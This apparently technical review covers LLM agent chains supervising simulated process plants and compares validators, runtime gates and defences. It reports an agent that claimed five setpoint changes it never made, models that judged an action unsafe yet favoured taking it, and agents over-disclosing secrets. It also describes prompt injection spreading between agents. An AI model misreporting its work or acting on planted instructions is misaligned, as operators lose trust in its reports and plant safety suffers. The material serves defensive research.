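Recording and checking every stage also made the structured chains two to three times as expensive as a single model. Median response times ranged from about 2 seconds in the lightest set-ups to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest. That delay is acceptable for the tank but too long for many other processes.

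### Why a valid message can be false

A format check can establish that a message has every required field and that the level is a number between 0 and 100, but not that the number is right. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows how large the gap between valid format and correct content can be. Rahman sent four versions of each of 60 cases, based on consumer-finance complaints, through decision, audit and escalation stages, all running on the model GLM-5.2. A stage succeeded only if its output had a valid format and contained a positive judgement of validity.

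| Evidence | Outputs with a valid format | Successful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 85 of 177 (48%) | 85 |
| Compressed, with details lost | 142 of 180 (79%) | 0 |
| Parts missing | 108 of 180 (60%) | 0 |
| Conflicting material added | 135 of 176 (77%) | 0 |

To an engineer who monitored only the format, the chain would have seemed to improve as its evidence got worse. The improvement was partly due to the low starting point, since fewer than half of the outputs based on intact evidence had a valid format. The experiment also ran only once, on one model.

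The zeros are less alarming than they look. The model itself judged validity, so a stage that correctly reported inadequate evidence counted as a failure. The audit stage flagged the damage in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs on degraded evidence, although 6 of them also contained false reassurance. The bigger problem came afterwards, when the escalation stage recovered in none of 112 cases. Rahman points out that a stage can recognise a problem without having the evidence or authority to fix it. The restriction field in the tank's message addresses this by naming a person and a gauge to read.

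Several other useful checks would also pass the tank's false reading:

| Check | What it establishes | Stops the false 45%? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The fields are present and the value is in range | No |
| Signature | The sensing stage sent the message and nobody altered it | No |
| Expiry time | The reading is recent | No |
| Comparison with the raw record | The message matches what the sensor reported | No |
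| Comparison with the flows | The level could have changed that fast | Yes |

Only the last check uses evidence from outside the level sensor. The others are still useful because they catch copying errors, tampering and stale data.

### When data reads like an instruction

Shift logs, manuals and maintenance tickets are also a risk, because a language model receives its instructions and data as text in the same prompt and can mistake one for the other, even without an attacker. For example, a manual might contain the sentence "Raise the level setpoint to 85% before starting the pump", written for commissioning an empty tank. An agent looking for background information could take it as an order.

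Someone who can write to a log or a ticket can exploit the same weakness deliberately by putting an instruction in the text. The agent that reads it may then repeat the instruction in its own message. The next agent sees a message from a trusted part of the chain, with no sign that the instruction came from an outsider. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simulated chemistry laboratory, hostile instructions given to one agent could spread through agents in other roles to the one that ran the equipment. The models tested dated from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era.

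Agents that trust each other can also disclose too much information. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 conversations in which one agent held sensitive information and another needed part of it for a task. They set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and measured how often it disclosed more than the task required. Raising trust from low to high increased that rate from 5% to 41% for a GPT model and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Results for Qwen and DeepSeek models fell in between.

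The paper also reports that trust made the agents more successful at their tasks. That finding is much less certain, because the success rates the paper gives for Llama-3-8B are identical to the model's over-exposure rates.

Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to over-exposure 41% of the time, compared with 20% for openly malicious ones. This is a concern for plants, where agents would be most active during emergencies. An agent that holds controller passwords might include them in a message to help another agent deal with a fault. The safest remedy is to keep the passwords in code that no language model can read.

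Xu, Qi and colleagues tested two other remedies. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents lowered Llama's rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. Adding a guardian agent to supervise disclosures lowered the high-trust rate to 36%. Both remedies required extra messages and time.

### Defences and their costs

Four design rules limit what hostile or misread text can do:

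| Defence | In the tank's chain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data apart from instructions | The model that reads the shift log returns only "leak", "drift" or "unknown", plus an entry number | A useful remark that fits none of these answers is lost |
| Authenticate senders | Each stage signs its messages, and the next stage rejects a bad signature | Engineers have to manage keys, and harmless damage to a message can stop the chain |
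| Give each role narrow permissions | The log reader cannot write setpoints | An unusual but correct recovery has to wait for a person |
| Let no message confer authority | The code that writes setpoints looks up approvals in the operator's own system | The chain waits if the operator is slow to respond |

Under the first rule, text in the log can still mislead the model into diagnosing "drift" when the tank is leaking, but the chain can then only make a capped setpoint reduction and call the operator, regardless of any instructions in the text. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more general designs, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL prevents untrusted data from determining a program's sequence of steps, and FIDES attaches labels that track whether data is trustworthy. Such systems enforce policies that someone has to write.

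The A2A protocol, an industry standard for communication between agents, lets an agent sign the card that describes it but does not define signatures for the messages themselves. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested signed lists of requirements in a chain that made decisions such as granting computer access. When an intermediary altered the list, the chain running on Qwen3-8B made a decision that broke a requirement in 79% of runs without signatures and in none with them. The signed chain prevented these violations by refusing to act, which it did in 98% of its runs with an altered list. A plant therefore needs a safe action for when the chain refuses. Averaged over all the tests, the signed version used 25% more tokens than ordinary structured messages.

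A signature does not protect against mistakes made before signing. Planting one hostile line in the text that the first agent read raised the rate of unsafe decisions from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% with gemma-4-12b. In every unsafe case under this attack, the agent had signed a list that was already wrong. All three models are small, and larger ones may resist better. Extra checks before signing blocked all of these unsafe decisions, but they also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. This result is a best case for the checks, because their word lists were derived from the same templates as the attacks.

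The rule about authority covers authentic messages that claim more authority than the sender has. If the decision agent writes that the operator has approved a setpoint of 78%, the signature proves only that the decision agent wrote the message. The code that writes setpoints should ignore the claim and look for the operator's own approval of that value, with its own expiry time. Otherwise an instruction in a maintenance ticket could be treated as the operator's after two or three handoffs.

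Telling every agent to be suspicious is a simpler defence, but it makes agents less useful. In the tests by Peigné and colleagues, agents given general safety instructions accepted between 52% and 61% of harmless but unusual requests, down from 87%. In a plant, many requests needed to recover from a fault will be unusual. Giving each agent a made-up memory of having handled a hostile message safely also reduced the spread of hostile instructions, and agents still accepted about 87% of harmless requests.

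## Comparing ways to check a proposed action

An agent chain ends in a proposed command, which a validator has to accept or reject. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good command, since an agent can identify a leak and then choose the command that empties the vessel fastest. An agent that can't tell a leak from a faulty sensor can still respond well by holding the valve and calling the operator. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for judging the action separately from the diagnosis.

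The most direct comparison of validators is *OperAItor*, in which Vyas and Mercangöz tried five different checks on the same simulated plant.

### The plant, the faults and the runs

The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, at about 63°C and 3 bar. The hydrogen leaves through a vent valve, and the liquid flows to a distillation column, which separates the acetone from the unreacted isopropanol by boiling. A reboiler heats the bottom of the column. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a holding vessel called the reflux drum. Pumps return about half of this liquid to the column (the reflux) and send the rest out as product, about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. The simulation is a test bed and doesn't copy an existing plant, since real plants run this reaction as a gas at much higher temperatures.

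The eleven interlocks protect four parts of the plant:

| Part | Interlocks that act without stopping the plant | Interlocks that stop the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | High temperature; pressure of 4.00 bar; high level; low level | Pressure of 4.35 bar |
| Column | None | High pressure; bottom tray nearly dry |
| Reboiler | Low level | High level |
| Reflux drum | None | High level; low level |

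The agents can change the setpoint of any of the eight control loops, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. One proposal can combine up to three commands.

Ten of the 20 scenarios contain a single fault: one of four pump failures, a restricted reactor outlet, a restricted hydrogen vent, a heater stuck at full power, a pressure sensor that reads low, a loss of condenser cooling, or a leak in the reflux drum. Seven scenarios combine two of these faults, and the other three combine three. In scenarios where the plant would trip without intervention, the fault lasts until at least ten minutes after the trip would have happened and then disappears. The agents have to keep the plant running until the fault disappears and for at least an hour afterwards, but they don't have to repair anything.

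Vyas and Mercangöz tested GPT-5 nano and three open models, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). All four models made one decision per fault, plus another if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. GPT-5 nano also ran the scenarios in a second mode, where it could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. Five checks, 20 scenarios and five combinations of model and mode make 500 runs.

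### Five checks, step by step

An **executability check** uses code to confirm that the command and its target exist and that any setpoint is within the permitted range. Every proposal in the study had to pass this check, and it was the only check in the unchecked setting.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well checks that need little computation catch invalid computer commands. Confirming that a command parses and that the named program exists caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting any valid ones. Checking the options as well caught 95.8% but rejected 10% of valid commands. None of these checks tests whether a valid command is the right one.

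Althoubi's results on file edits suggest that including the value the agent expects to replace in each plant command would be useful. Edits that named a line number corrupted 99.1% of files once the text had moved by one line, while edits that quoted the exact text to replace never caused an undetected error. If an operator has already moved a tank's setpoint from 60% to 50%, the command "change 60% to 45%" fails and leaves the setpoint at 50%, whereas "lower by 15 points" takes it to 35%.

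**LLM judge.** A second call to the same model reviews the proposed commands, given the plant's state, the diagnosis, the recovery plan and the command limits. It uses written criteria to assess whether the action addresses the suspected fault, moves the controls in the right direction, stays away from protective limits and is proportionate. The judge returns a verdict with its reasons, the risks and a suggestion. The agent can revise a rejected proposal, making up to four proposals in all. If the judge accepts none of them, the chain sends no new command.

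In a **digital twin** check, code copies the plant's current state into a simulation and runs it forward 30 minutes for each proposed action, and once with no action.

1. The forecast keeps the present faults active and leaves out any later events.
2. A proposal passes if it brings the plant back to normal for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new serious alarm.
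3. If no proposal passes, code ranks them against doing nothing. It prefers no trip to a trip, and a later trip to an earlier one.
4. The best proposal goes ahead if it beats doing nothing, and the agent decides again ten minutes later.

The test in step 2 is hard to pass. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, its first proposal passed in only 3% of them, so many of the decisions depended on the ranking.

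**ADMIT gates T0 to T3.** ADMIT requires the agent to file a structured record with each action, and fixed code checks the record in stages. A trusted ledger holds the current measurements, alarms and trends. Diagnoses written by a language model count only as hypotheses. Applied to the tank, the gates would work like this:

| Gate | What code checks | A tank proposal that fails |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record | The record is complete and its references exist | It cites "level sensor 3", which the tank doesn't have |
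| T1, evidence | The ledger contains the cited evidence, and this command allows that kind of evidence | Its only evidence is the detection agent's word "leak" |
| T2, hazard | The record names the relevant hazard | It adds water without mentioning overflow |
| T3, authority and procedure | The agent may give this command in the current operating mode, and the record lists the required steps | It omits the step of verifying the level reading |

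Strong results elsewhere can't offset a failed gate, because ADMITBench calculates a weighted score only for actions that pass every gate. An action that was perfect except for a complete lack of authority would average 0.80 by those weights, but under ADMIT it gets no score. Misra and colleagues also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so an agent can pass without acting on the plant. They designed ADMITBench to evaluate advice offline and state that it does not authorise physical execution. OperAItor adapts the ADMIT gates to block commands during a run.

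**ADMIT gate T4.** This gate adds a 30-minute forecast. It converts each protected measurement into a safety margin:

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀) for an upper limit

m = (s − L) / (s₀ − L) for a lower limit

Here s is the forecast value, s₀ the normal value and L the protective limit. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The plant's margin at any moment is the smallest of these. T4 rejects an action if the forecast crosses a protective limit, or if

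lowest margin with the action < lowest margin with no action − 0.2

For the tank, s₀ is 60% and L is 90%. If the level would peak at 66% with no action, the margin is (90 − 66)/30 = 0.8. An action must then keep the margin at 0.6 or more. An action that takes the level to 70% passes with a margin of 0.67, but one that takes it to 75% fails with a margin of 0.5, although the level stays 15 points below the trip.

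The 0.2 rule can allow a large total change when an agent decides repeatedly, because each comparison starts from the latest setpoint. Raising the tank's setpoint by five points gives a margin of 0.17, so it passes. Five such increases in a row would all pass and take the level from 60% to 85%. A cap on the total change would prevent this.

### How many plant stops each check prevented

Against the 18 stops without agents, the counts out of 20 were:

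| Model and mode | Unchecked | LLM judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, one decision per fault | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

(The paper also reports savings in dollars. It charges an assumed $20,000 for each stop, so the savings mostly follow the stop counts.)

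The checks helped most where the unchecked agent did worst, which was when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes and so had more chances to do harm. The twin and the gates cut its stops from nine to five or six, but the LLM judge made things slightly worse because it approved some actions that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped.

For Qwen and Mistral, the choice of check hardly mattered, probably because the benchmark left little to improve. Most settings failed in seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a drum leak. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within limits in any of the four condenser scenarios. Most of the other faults were easier. The right response to a failed pump, for example, is to start the spare. A model that already handles the easy scenarios and can't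 do much about the hard ones stops seven times whichever validator it has.

Blocking bad commands probably explains only part of Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7, the result that seems to support the gates most strongly. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked Llama agent did nothing. With T0 to T3, it started a spare pump within two and a half minutes. A gate can't start a pump, so something else in that setting must have prompted the agent to act, perhaps the structured record or the feedback after a rejection. Those four scenarios could account for four of the six stops avoided.

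Adding the forecast to the gates did not help overall. Going from T0–T3 to T0–T4 raised the number of stops in three rows of the table and lowered it in one. A plausible explanation is that a rejection leaves the plant with no new action, even when it is already heading for a trip. If a plan would delay a trip by 15 minutes without preventing it, the forecast still crosses a limit and T4 rejects the plan. The digital-twin setting would carry out the same plan because it ranks a later trip above an earlier one.

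Needless rejections can also result from errors in the agent's records. Most ADMIT rejections involved problems such as missing or out-of-order procedure steps, or citations of evidence that was not in the ledger. An agent that proposes the right pump but submits a poor record can use up its four attempts while the drum empties, which may be why Qwen did slightly worse with T0–T3. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends that rejection messages include the limit the action would break, the size of the violation, and the equipment responsible, since a bare refusal gives the model little information about what to correct.

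### Two actions that made things worse

The drum-leak scenario shows how a reasonable-looking command can make the plant trip sooner. Normally, about 153 kilomoles of liquid an hour flow from the condenser into the drum, of which 80 return to the column as reflux and 73 leave as product. The leak starts at minute 10 and removes another 100 kilomoles an hour. As the level falls, the drum's controller shuts off the product flow to save liquid, so the drum's net loss is only about 27 kilomoles an hour. Without an agent, the low-level interlock stops the plant at about minute 46.

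The unchecked agent, GPT-5 nano, lowered the drum's level setpoint. This shrinks the controller's error while the level is falling, but once the level is above the setpoint, the controller lets product out again. At the normal product rate, the loss rises from 27 to about 100 kilomoles an hour. The plant stopped at about minute 23, half the time it would have lasted with no agent.

The command named a real controller and a permitted value, so it passed the executability check. It could also pass T0 to T3 with a well-written record, because those gates don't calculate what happens to the liquid. A forecast shows the problem within 15 minutes of simulated time. In the digital-twin setting, the chain instead reduced the plant's feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column's controller responds to a higher target by using less reflux, so the drum had enough liquid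 to last until the leak ended.

More information did not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. In a follow-up on six scenarios that had gone wrong, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra material, including an operating manual and descriptions of the control loops. No version of the prompt avoided a stop in more than 4 of 12 runs. In several runs, both models kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining.

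The hydrogen-vent scenario is slower, and the harm appears in a different unit. The vent gradually loses four-fifths of its capacity, so pressure builds in the reactor. Without an agent, the plant runs until about minute 178, when the reboiler overfills. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed and changed the reactor's pressure setpoint. This kept the plant running past minute 178, and under the benchmark's rules the fault disappeared about ten minutes later. But the repeated changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the reflux drum ran low. The unchecked run stopped at about minute 237, and the run with the LLM judge stopped at about minute 246.

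An operator or a judge who watched only the reactor would have seen the fault end with the plant still running. The digital-twin run survived to the end of the scenario. A 30-minute forecast made in the first hour could not have covered a trip in the fourth hour, so repeating the forecast at each decision must have protected the plant. The outcome also depends partly on the length of the test. Scoring in this scenario ended at about minute 248, and the judge's run would have counted as a success if scoring had ended two minutes earlier. Some of the runs counted as successes may also have been close to a shutdown.

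### How far to trust the comparison

Each combination of model, mode, check and scenario ran only once, so the drop from nine stops to five for GPT-5 nano could easily be luck. Even if the check had changed the outcome in only four scenarios, all for the better, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. For Llama's drop from 13 stops to 7, the equivalent figure is one in 32 at best. The evidence is weaker still for the two cases in which the judge seems to have added two stops.

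The settings also differed in ways other than the check, so the figures don't isolate its effect. Both ADMIT settings used a language model to draw up the recovery plan, but the paper does not specify whether the others did. After a failed check, the twin setting could choose the least bad proposal, while the judge and ADMIT settings did nothing. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped develop ADMIT, so a test by another group would be useful.

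The gates have had only a small test. Vyas and Mercangöz gave them one deliberately bad proposal in each of 20 scenarios, and the gates blocked 12. Of the blocked proposals, four would have bypassed a protective function, six included drastic measures without the required evidence and two left out procedure steps. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or wrong limits in the plant's profile, the file of rules the gates apply, can produce misleading verdicts.

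All four models are small. A current model would presumably propose fewer bad actions, leaving a validator less to catch, and it might also do better as the judge.

OperAItor's most generous assumption was that its digital twin exactly copied the simulated plant and started from its true state, including the true faults. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) shows how much protection can be lost when a model doesn't match the real equipment. Rafy simulated a small power grid and generated commands at random, without a language model, so that many would overload lines or cut off part of the grid. In 500 trials under simulated attack, 421 commands were unsafe. A format check let all 421 through, while a forecast blocked them all, but the forecast used the same model that defined "unsafe".

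Rafy then made the real grid differ from the model:

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted, wrong load measurements | Unsafe commands accepted, line limits lower than in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Wrong limits did more damage than wrong loads because the errors in the limits all went in the same direction, while the errors in the loads partly cancelled out. A plant engineer can recover some of the lost protection by checking forecasts against stricter limits, but this also blocks some safe actions.

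Suppose the twin models the tank's pump as drawing 5 litres a second when it really draws 4.5. If the inlet valve stays in one position, the forecast is 9 percentage points too low after 30 minutes. A predicted peak of 82% could then mean a real level of 91%, which is above the trip level. This error would make the test for crossing a limit unreliable, but it would have little effect on T4's 0.2 comparison because it shifts the forecasts with and without the action equally.

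A wrong starting state is worse. Take the slipped sensor again, which reads 45% when the tank is 60% full, and the mistaken diagnosis of a 5-litre-a-second leak. The decision agent proposes raising the setpoint to 78%:

| Check | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Accept | 78% is a permitted setpoint |
| LLM judge | Accept | Building up a reserve is a sensible response to a leak |
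| Twin that starts from the chain's messages | Accept | With the supposed leak, the level holds at 45%, whereas without the change it falls at first |
| Twin that starts from the true state | Reject | The tank trips within 10 to 20 minutes |
| ADMIT T0–T3 | Depends | The record has to list a verified level reading, but an agent can list a step that nobody performed |

OperAItor tested its twin in only the fourth of these situations. A real chain would have to estimate the starting state from sensors, and a forecast based on a wrong estimate can make a bad action look better than doing nothing.

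### When an LLM judge is worth having

OperAItor's results count against LLM judges, but its setup was close to the worst possible one, with a small model reviewing its own proposals. The argument for a judge is that it can start from written criteria and ordinary documents, while the other checks need more preparation. A digital twin needs a dynamic model of the plant, and the one in OperAItor has 113 variables. ADMIT needs engineers to write out procedures, hazards and permissions in a form that code can read.

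A judge can also use evidence that no simulation contains. For example, a shift-log entry about work on the tank's level sensor might lead it to object to the 78% setpoint. None of the other checks would use the entry unless somebody had first turned it into data.

*AgentTrust* (2026) provides the best evidence for this kind of use. On 630 actions by software agents, fixed rules alone missed 6.1% of threats. Adding a judge that intervened only when it was confident cut this to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. The judge mostly caught actions whose danger depended on their purpose, which the rules could not recognise. The rules still applied to every action, so the judge could flag more actions but could not clear any that the rules had flagged.

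Judges also do well when someone has already written down what counts as safe. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, a judge with a rubric for each task agreed with a human on 48 of 50 answers and was stricter than the human on the other two. But it scored the answers afterwards, against known hazards, whereas a judge in a plant has to handle faults for which nobody has prepared a rubric.

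No test of a stronger judge on a process plant appears to have been published by December 2026. Results from other tasks suggest that better models help, though not enough to rely on a judge alone:

- In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges reviewed software fixes. GPT-5 mini accepted 60.6% of the fixes that failed their tests, and the much newer GPT-6 Sol accepted 36.7%. Both accepted more bad fixes from better coding agents, so upgrading the agent that proposes actions can weaken a judge that nobody has changed.
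- In *trajectory-judge* (2026), judges of two sizes, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, caught every case in which an agent used the wrong tool. The smaller one also flagged every faultless run, while the larger flagged none.
- In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges looked for agents that claimed success without achieving it. Even with the full task description, no judge scored above 0.65 on one of the benchmarks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

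The result for the 8-billion-parameter judge shows why validators need to be tested on good actions as well as bad ones. A judge that rejected everything would catch every harmful command, but in OperAItor it would have brought back the 18 plant stops.

Using a different model as the judge should help somewhat. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among several different models identified correct answers better than a model reviewing its own answers did, on all seven reasoning benchmarks. But different models can still make many of the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from two model families, and on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict.

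### Combining the checks

These checks fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use several. Executability checks and gates take little computing time and can run first. A forecast comes next if the plant has a good enough model, since it is the only one of the five checks that calculates where the liquid will go. An LLM judge can then read the logs and procedures. It should be able to stop an action or refer it to the operator, but not to approve one that a gate or forecast has rejected.

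Asking the decision agent to check its own proposal is not enough; code outside the language model has to enforce the verdict. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found cases, in three kinds of model, where a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still favoured taking it.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports rare results from live equipment, which suggest how often such code might have to step in. An agent adjusted setpoints on a plant that cools and dries air. Over 14 runs, the safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25 of them, 15 because the agent had tried to change a setpoint that was off limits for that run. The layer also capped the total change. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting more change after it had reached the cap.

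In another run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. Twice it noted that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. No check on proposed actions can catch this, because there was no action to check. Comparing the agent's reports with the controller's command log would have caught the first false report.

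## Placing hard limits outside the language model

With the best validators in *OperAItor*, five of the 20 scenarios still ended in a plant stop. A designer therefore also needs limits that hold however bad the chain's proposals are. Engineers usually use a simple mechanism that they can analyse completely to restrict a complex one that they can't.

### Simplex and shielding

This approach is older than language models. In the late 1990s, control engineers wanted to try complicated new controllers on equipment where a mistake would be dangerous. They developed the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025):

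- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe
- a simple, safe controller for dangerous situations
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex because engineers still can't fully verify realistic systems with learned components. Shielding applies the same principle to single actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a shield as a monitor that corrects a learning system's unsafe actions as the system runs.

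The monitor has to switch control while the safe controller can still recover. In the tank, the chain that chooses setpoints is the high-performance part, and the safe controller could be a rule that shuts the inlet. Suppose the monitor checks the level once a minute and the valve takes a minute to close. With the inlet fully open, the level can rise 3 percentage points between checks and another 0.75 while the valve closes. To stay below the 90% trip, the monitor has to switch at 86.25% or lower.

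The safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that Simplex can give the complex controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for this region. If engineers calculate the region cautiously, the monitor takes over during harmless excursions. Jäger and colleagues address this by switching between several safe controllers. Filters that correct individual actions are prone to chattering, in which the output flips rapidly back and forth.

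Both methods also depend on accurate measurements. If the tank's level sensor has drifted 15 percentage points too low, it reads 71.25% when the true level is 86.25%, so the monitor does nothing. The monitor needs its own level gauge.

### Limits that hold for any model

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when engineers can replace the language model without repeating the whole safety argument. Every command has to pass through the gate, a separately certified fallback has to take over after a rejection, and the gate has to define the whole set of allowed actions instead of testing proposals one at a time.

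The last condition matters because agents retry. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent. An agent that keeps submitting different unsafe proposals has a 40% chance of getting one accepted within ten attempts and a 92% chance within 50. This can happen without any bad intent, which is one reason to limit retries.

If a fixed calculation defines the allowed set, the risk has a simple bound:

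chance of breaking a limit ≤ Γ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state of the plant ever leaves the range the gate assumes, and η is the remaining risk in the certified design, including the fallback. If these are 1% and 0.1%, the total risk is at most 1.1%, even if the language model's outputs are aimed at causing an accident. A poor model triggers more rejections but doesn't raise the bound.

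Suppose engineers know that the tank's sensor could read up to 15 points low. A setpoint of s then produces a true level between s and s + 15. To keep the level between 20% and the 80% alarm, the gate allows setpoints from 20% to 65% (ignoring overshoot). It rejects the 78% setpoint from the mistaken leak diagnosis without checking for a leak. If the sensor's error were at most 5 points, the gate could allow setpoints up to 75%.

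No gate can make up for missing evidence, though. Suppose adding water is safe if the tank is leaking and unsafe if the sensor has slipped. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the gate allows the action when it is unsafe, β is the chance that it forbids the action when it is safe, and δ measures how well the readings separate the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With δ = 0.3, a gate that allows the unsafe action 5% of the time must forbid the safe one at least 65% of the time. The chain can still hold the valve, which is safe in both cases, or hand over to the fallback, and an extra instrument would raise δ.

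### A gate on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) puts a fixed gate around a language model and compares the result with conventional control. The plant is a simulated column that separates two liquids to a specification of 99% of the lighter liquid in the top product and 1% in the bottom. Adjusting one product strongly affects the other, which makes the column a standard test for controllers.

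The design uses a single language-model call every five minutes:

1. An observer, written in ordinary code, collects the measurements.
2. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes a target for each product and gives a reason.
3. A critic, also ordinary code, checks that the targets are physically possible and in the right order.
4. The gate copies the simulated plant and runs it forward 30 minutes with the proposed targets. It assumes that the automatic controllers work normally and the feed does not change.
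5. The gate compares the forecast with nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the forecast breaks one, the gate substitutes the last accepted target and records the margin to every limit.
6. The automatic controllers move the valves towards the accepted targets.

Rosenthal measured performance by integrated absolute error (IAE), which adds up the distance from the specification over time:

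IAE = ∫ |measured value − specification| dt

A product that is one percentage point (0.01) off for an hour has an IAE of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. Smaller is better.

The study compared four arrangements. One used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds to the tank's method a term for how fast the error is changing. Another used linear model-predictive control (MPC), which calculates the best adjustments from a simplified model of the plant. The other two placed the agent above the MPC, with and without the gate. These are the errors at the column's normal operating point, with medians of ten runs for the agent:

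| Disturbance | PID | MPC | Agent over MPC | Agent over MPC, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | No interventions |
| Feed rate down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| Share of lighter liquid in feed up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Share of lighter liquid in feed down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

MPC did best in three of the four cases. The agent appeared to beat it in the third row, but this was probably due to a difference in set-up, since nearly all of the agent's proposals there repeated the specification.

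Rosenthal then tested 16 operating points away from normal. The agent's 95th-percentile error was about ten times MPC's when the plant was already at its specification and had to reject a disturbance, but 36% of MPC's when the plant had to reach the specification from unsuitable starting conditions. Linear MPC is weak in the second case because its simplified model fits poorly, and the agent can compensate by choosing different targets along the way.

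That success should be discounted somewhat. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs in the second test failed, so the comparison probably covers only the rest. Rosenthal also didn't test nonlinear MPC or a version that changes its tuning with the operating point, and either might have closed the gap. With another model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs in the second test finished. It was also worse than MPC at rejecting disturbances, though by a factor of about 1.7 instead of ten.

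### What the gate caught, and what it got wrong

The gate was most useful against a fault that Rosenthal calls the passive follower. When the feed rate rose by 20% at one high-load operating point, the products drifted from their specification. In six of ten ungated runs, the agent moved its targets to match the drifting products, as if they were the new specification. The worst run had an integral absolute error (IAE) of 11.46, equal to missing the specification by 19 percentage points for an hour. With the gate, the worst IAE was 0.774, and the median fell from 6.40 to 0.49.

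But the gate contained the fault without correcting it. Each early step away from the specification was small, and its 30-minute forecast stayed within all nine limits, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate started blocking steps, the last target it had accepted had also drifted from the specification, and the gate kept substituting that target. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the specification within the hour. In an earlier set of runs, 7 of the gate's 48 interventions blocked the agent's attempts to return, although this did not happen again in the larger test.

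Adding one line to the prompt worked better. It clarified whether to hold the specification or follow the plant, and the fault disappeared in all ten runs without a gate. The median error fell to 0.126. The line also eliminated a similar fault that had appeared in five of ten runs at another operating point. Rosenthal tested the new prompt on only one model, and no prompt can guarantee a model's behavior, so the gate is still worth keeping. If a gate intervenes repeatedly, an engineer should look for the cause, since the gate may be hiding a fault that is easy to fix.

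In 200 gated runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Most of these blocks had nothing to do with the passive follower: 534 happened because the gate's upper limit for the top product's purity was 99%, the same as the target. After a disturbance, the automatic controllers often settled up to 0.06 percentage points above the target. The gate treated this as a violation, although slightly purer product is hardly a hazard.

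At one operating point, this mistake made the plant impossible to run. The gate rejected the specification itself at the first decision and had no earlier accepted target to substitute, so all 50 runs ended immediately. Without the gate, the agent had behaved well at the same operating point.

Rosenthal divides the 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal with a better target | 318 |
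| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no substitute | 51 |

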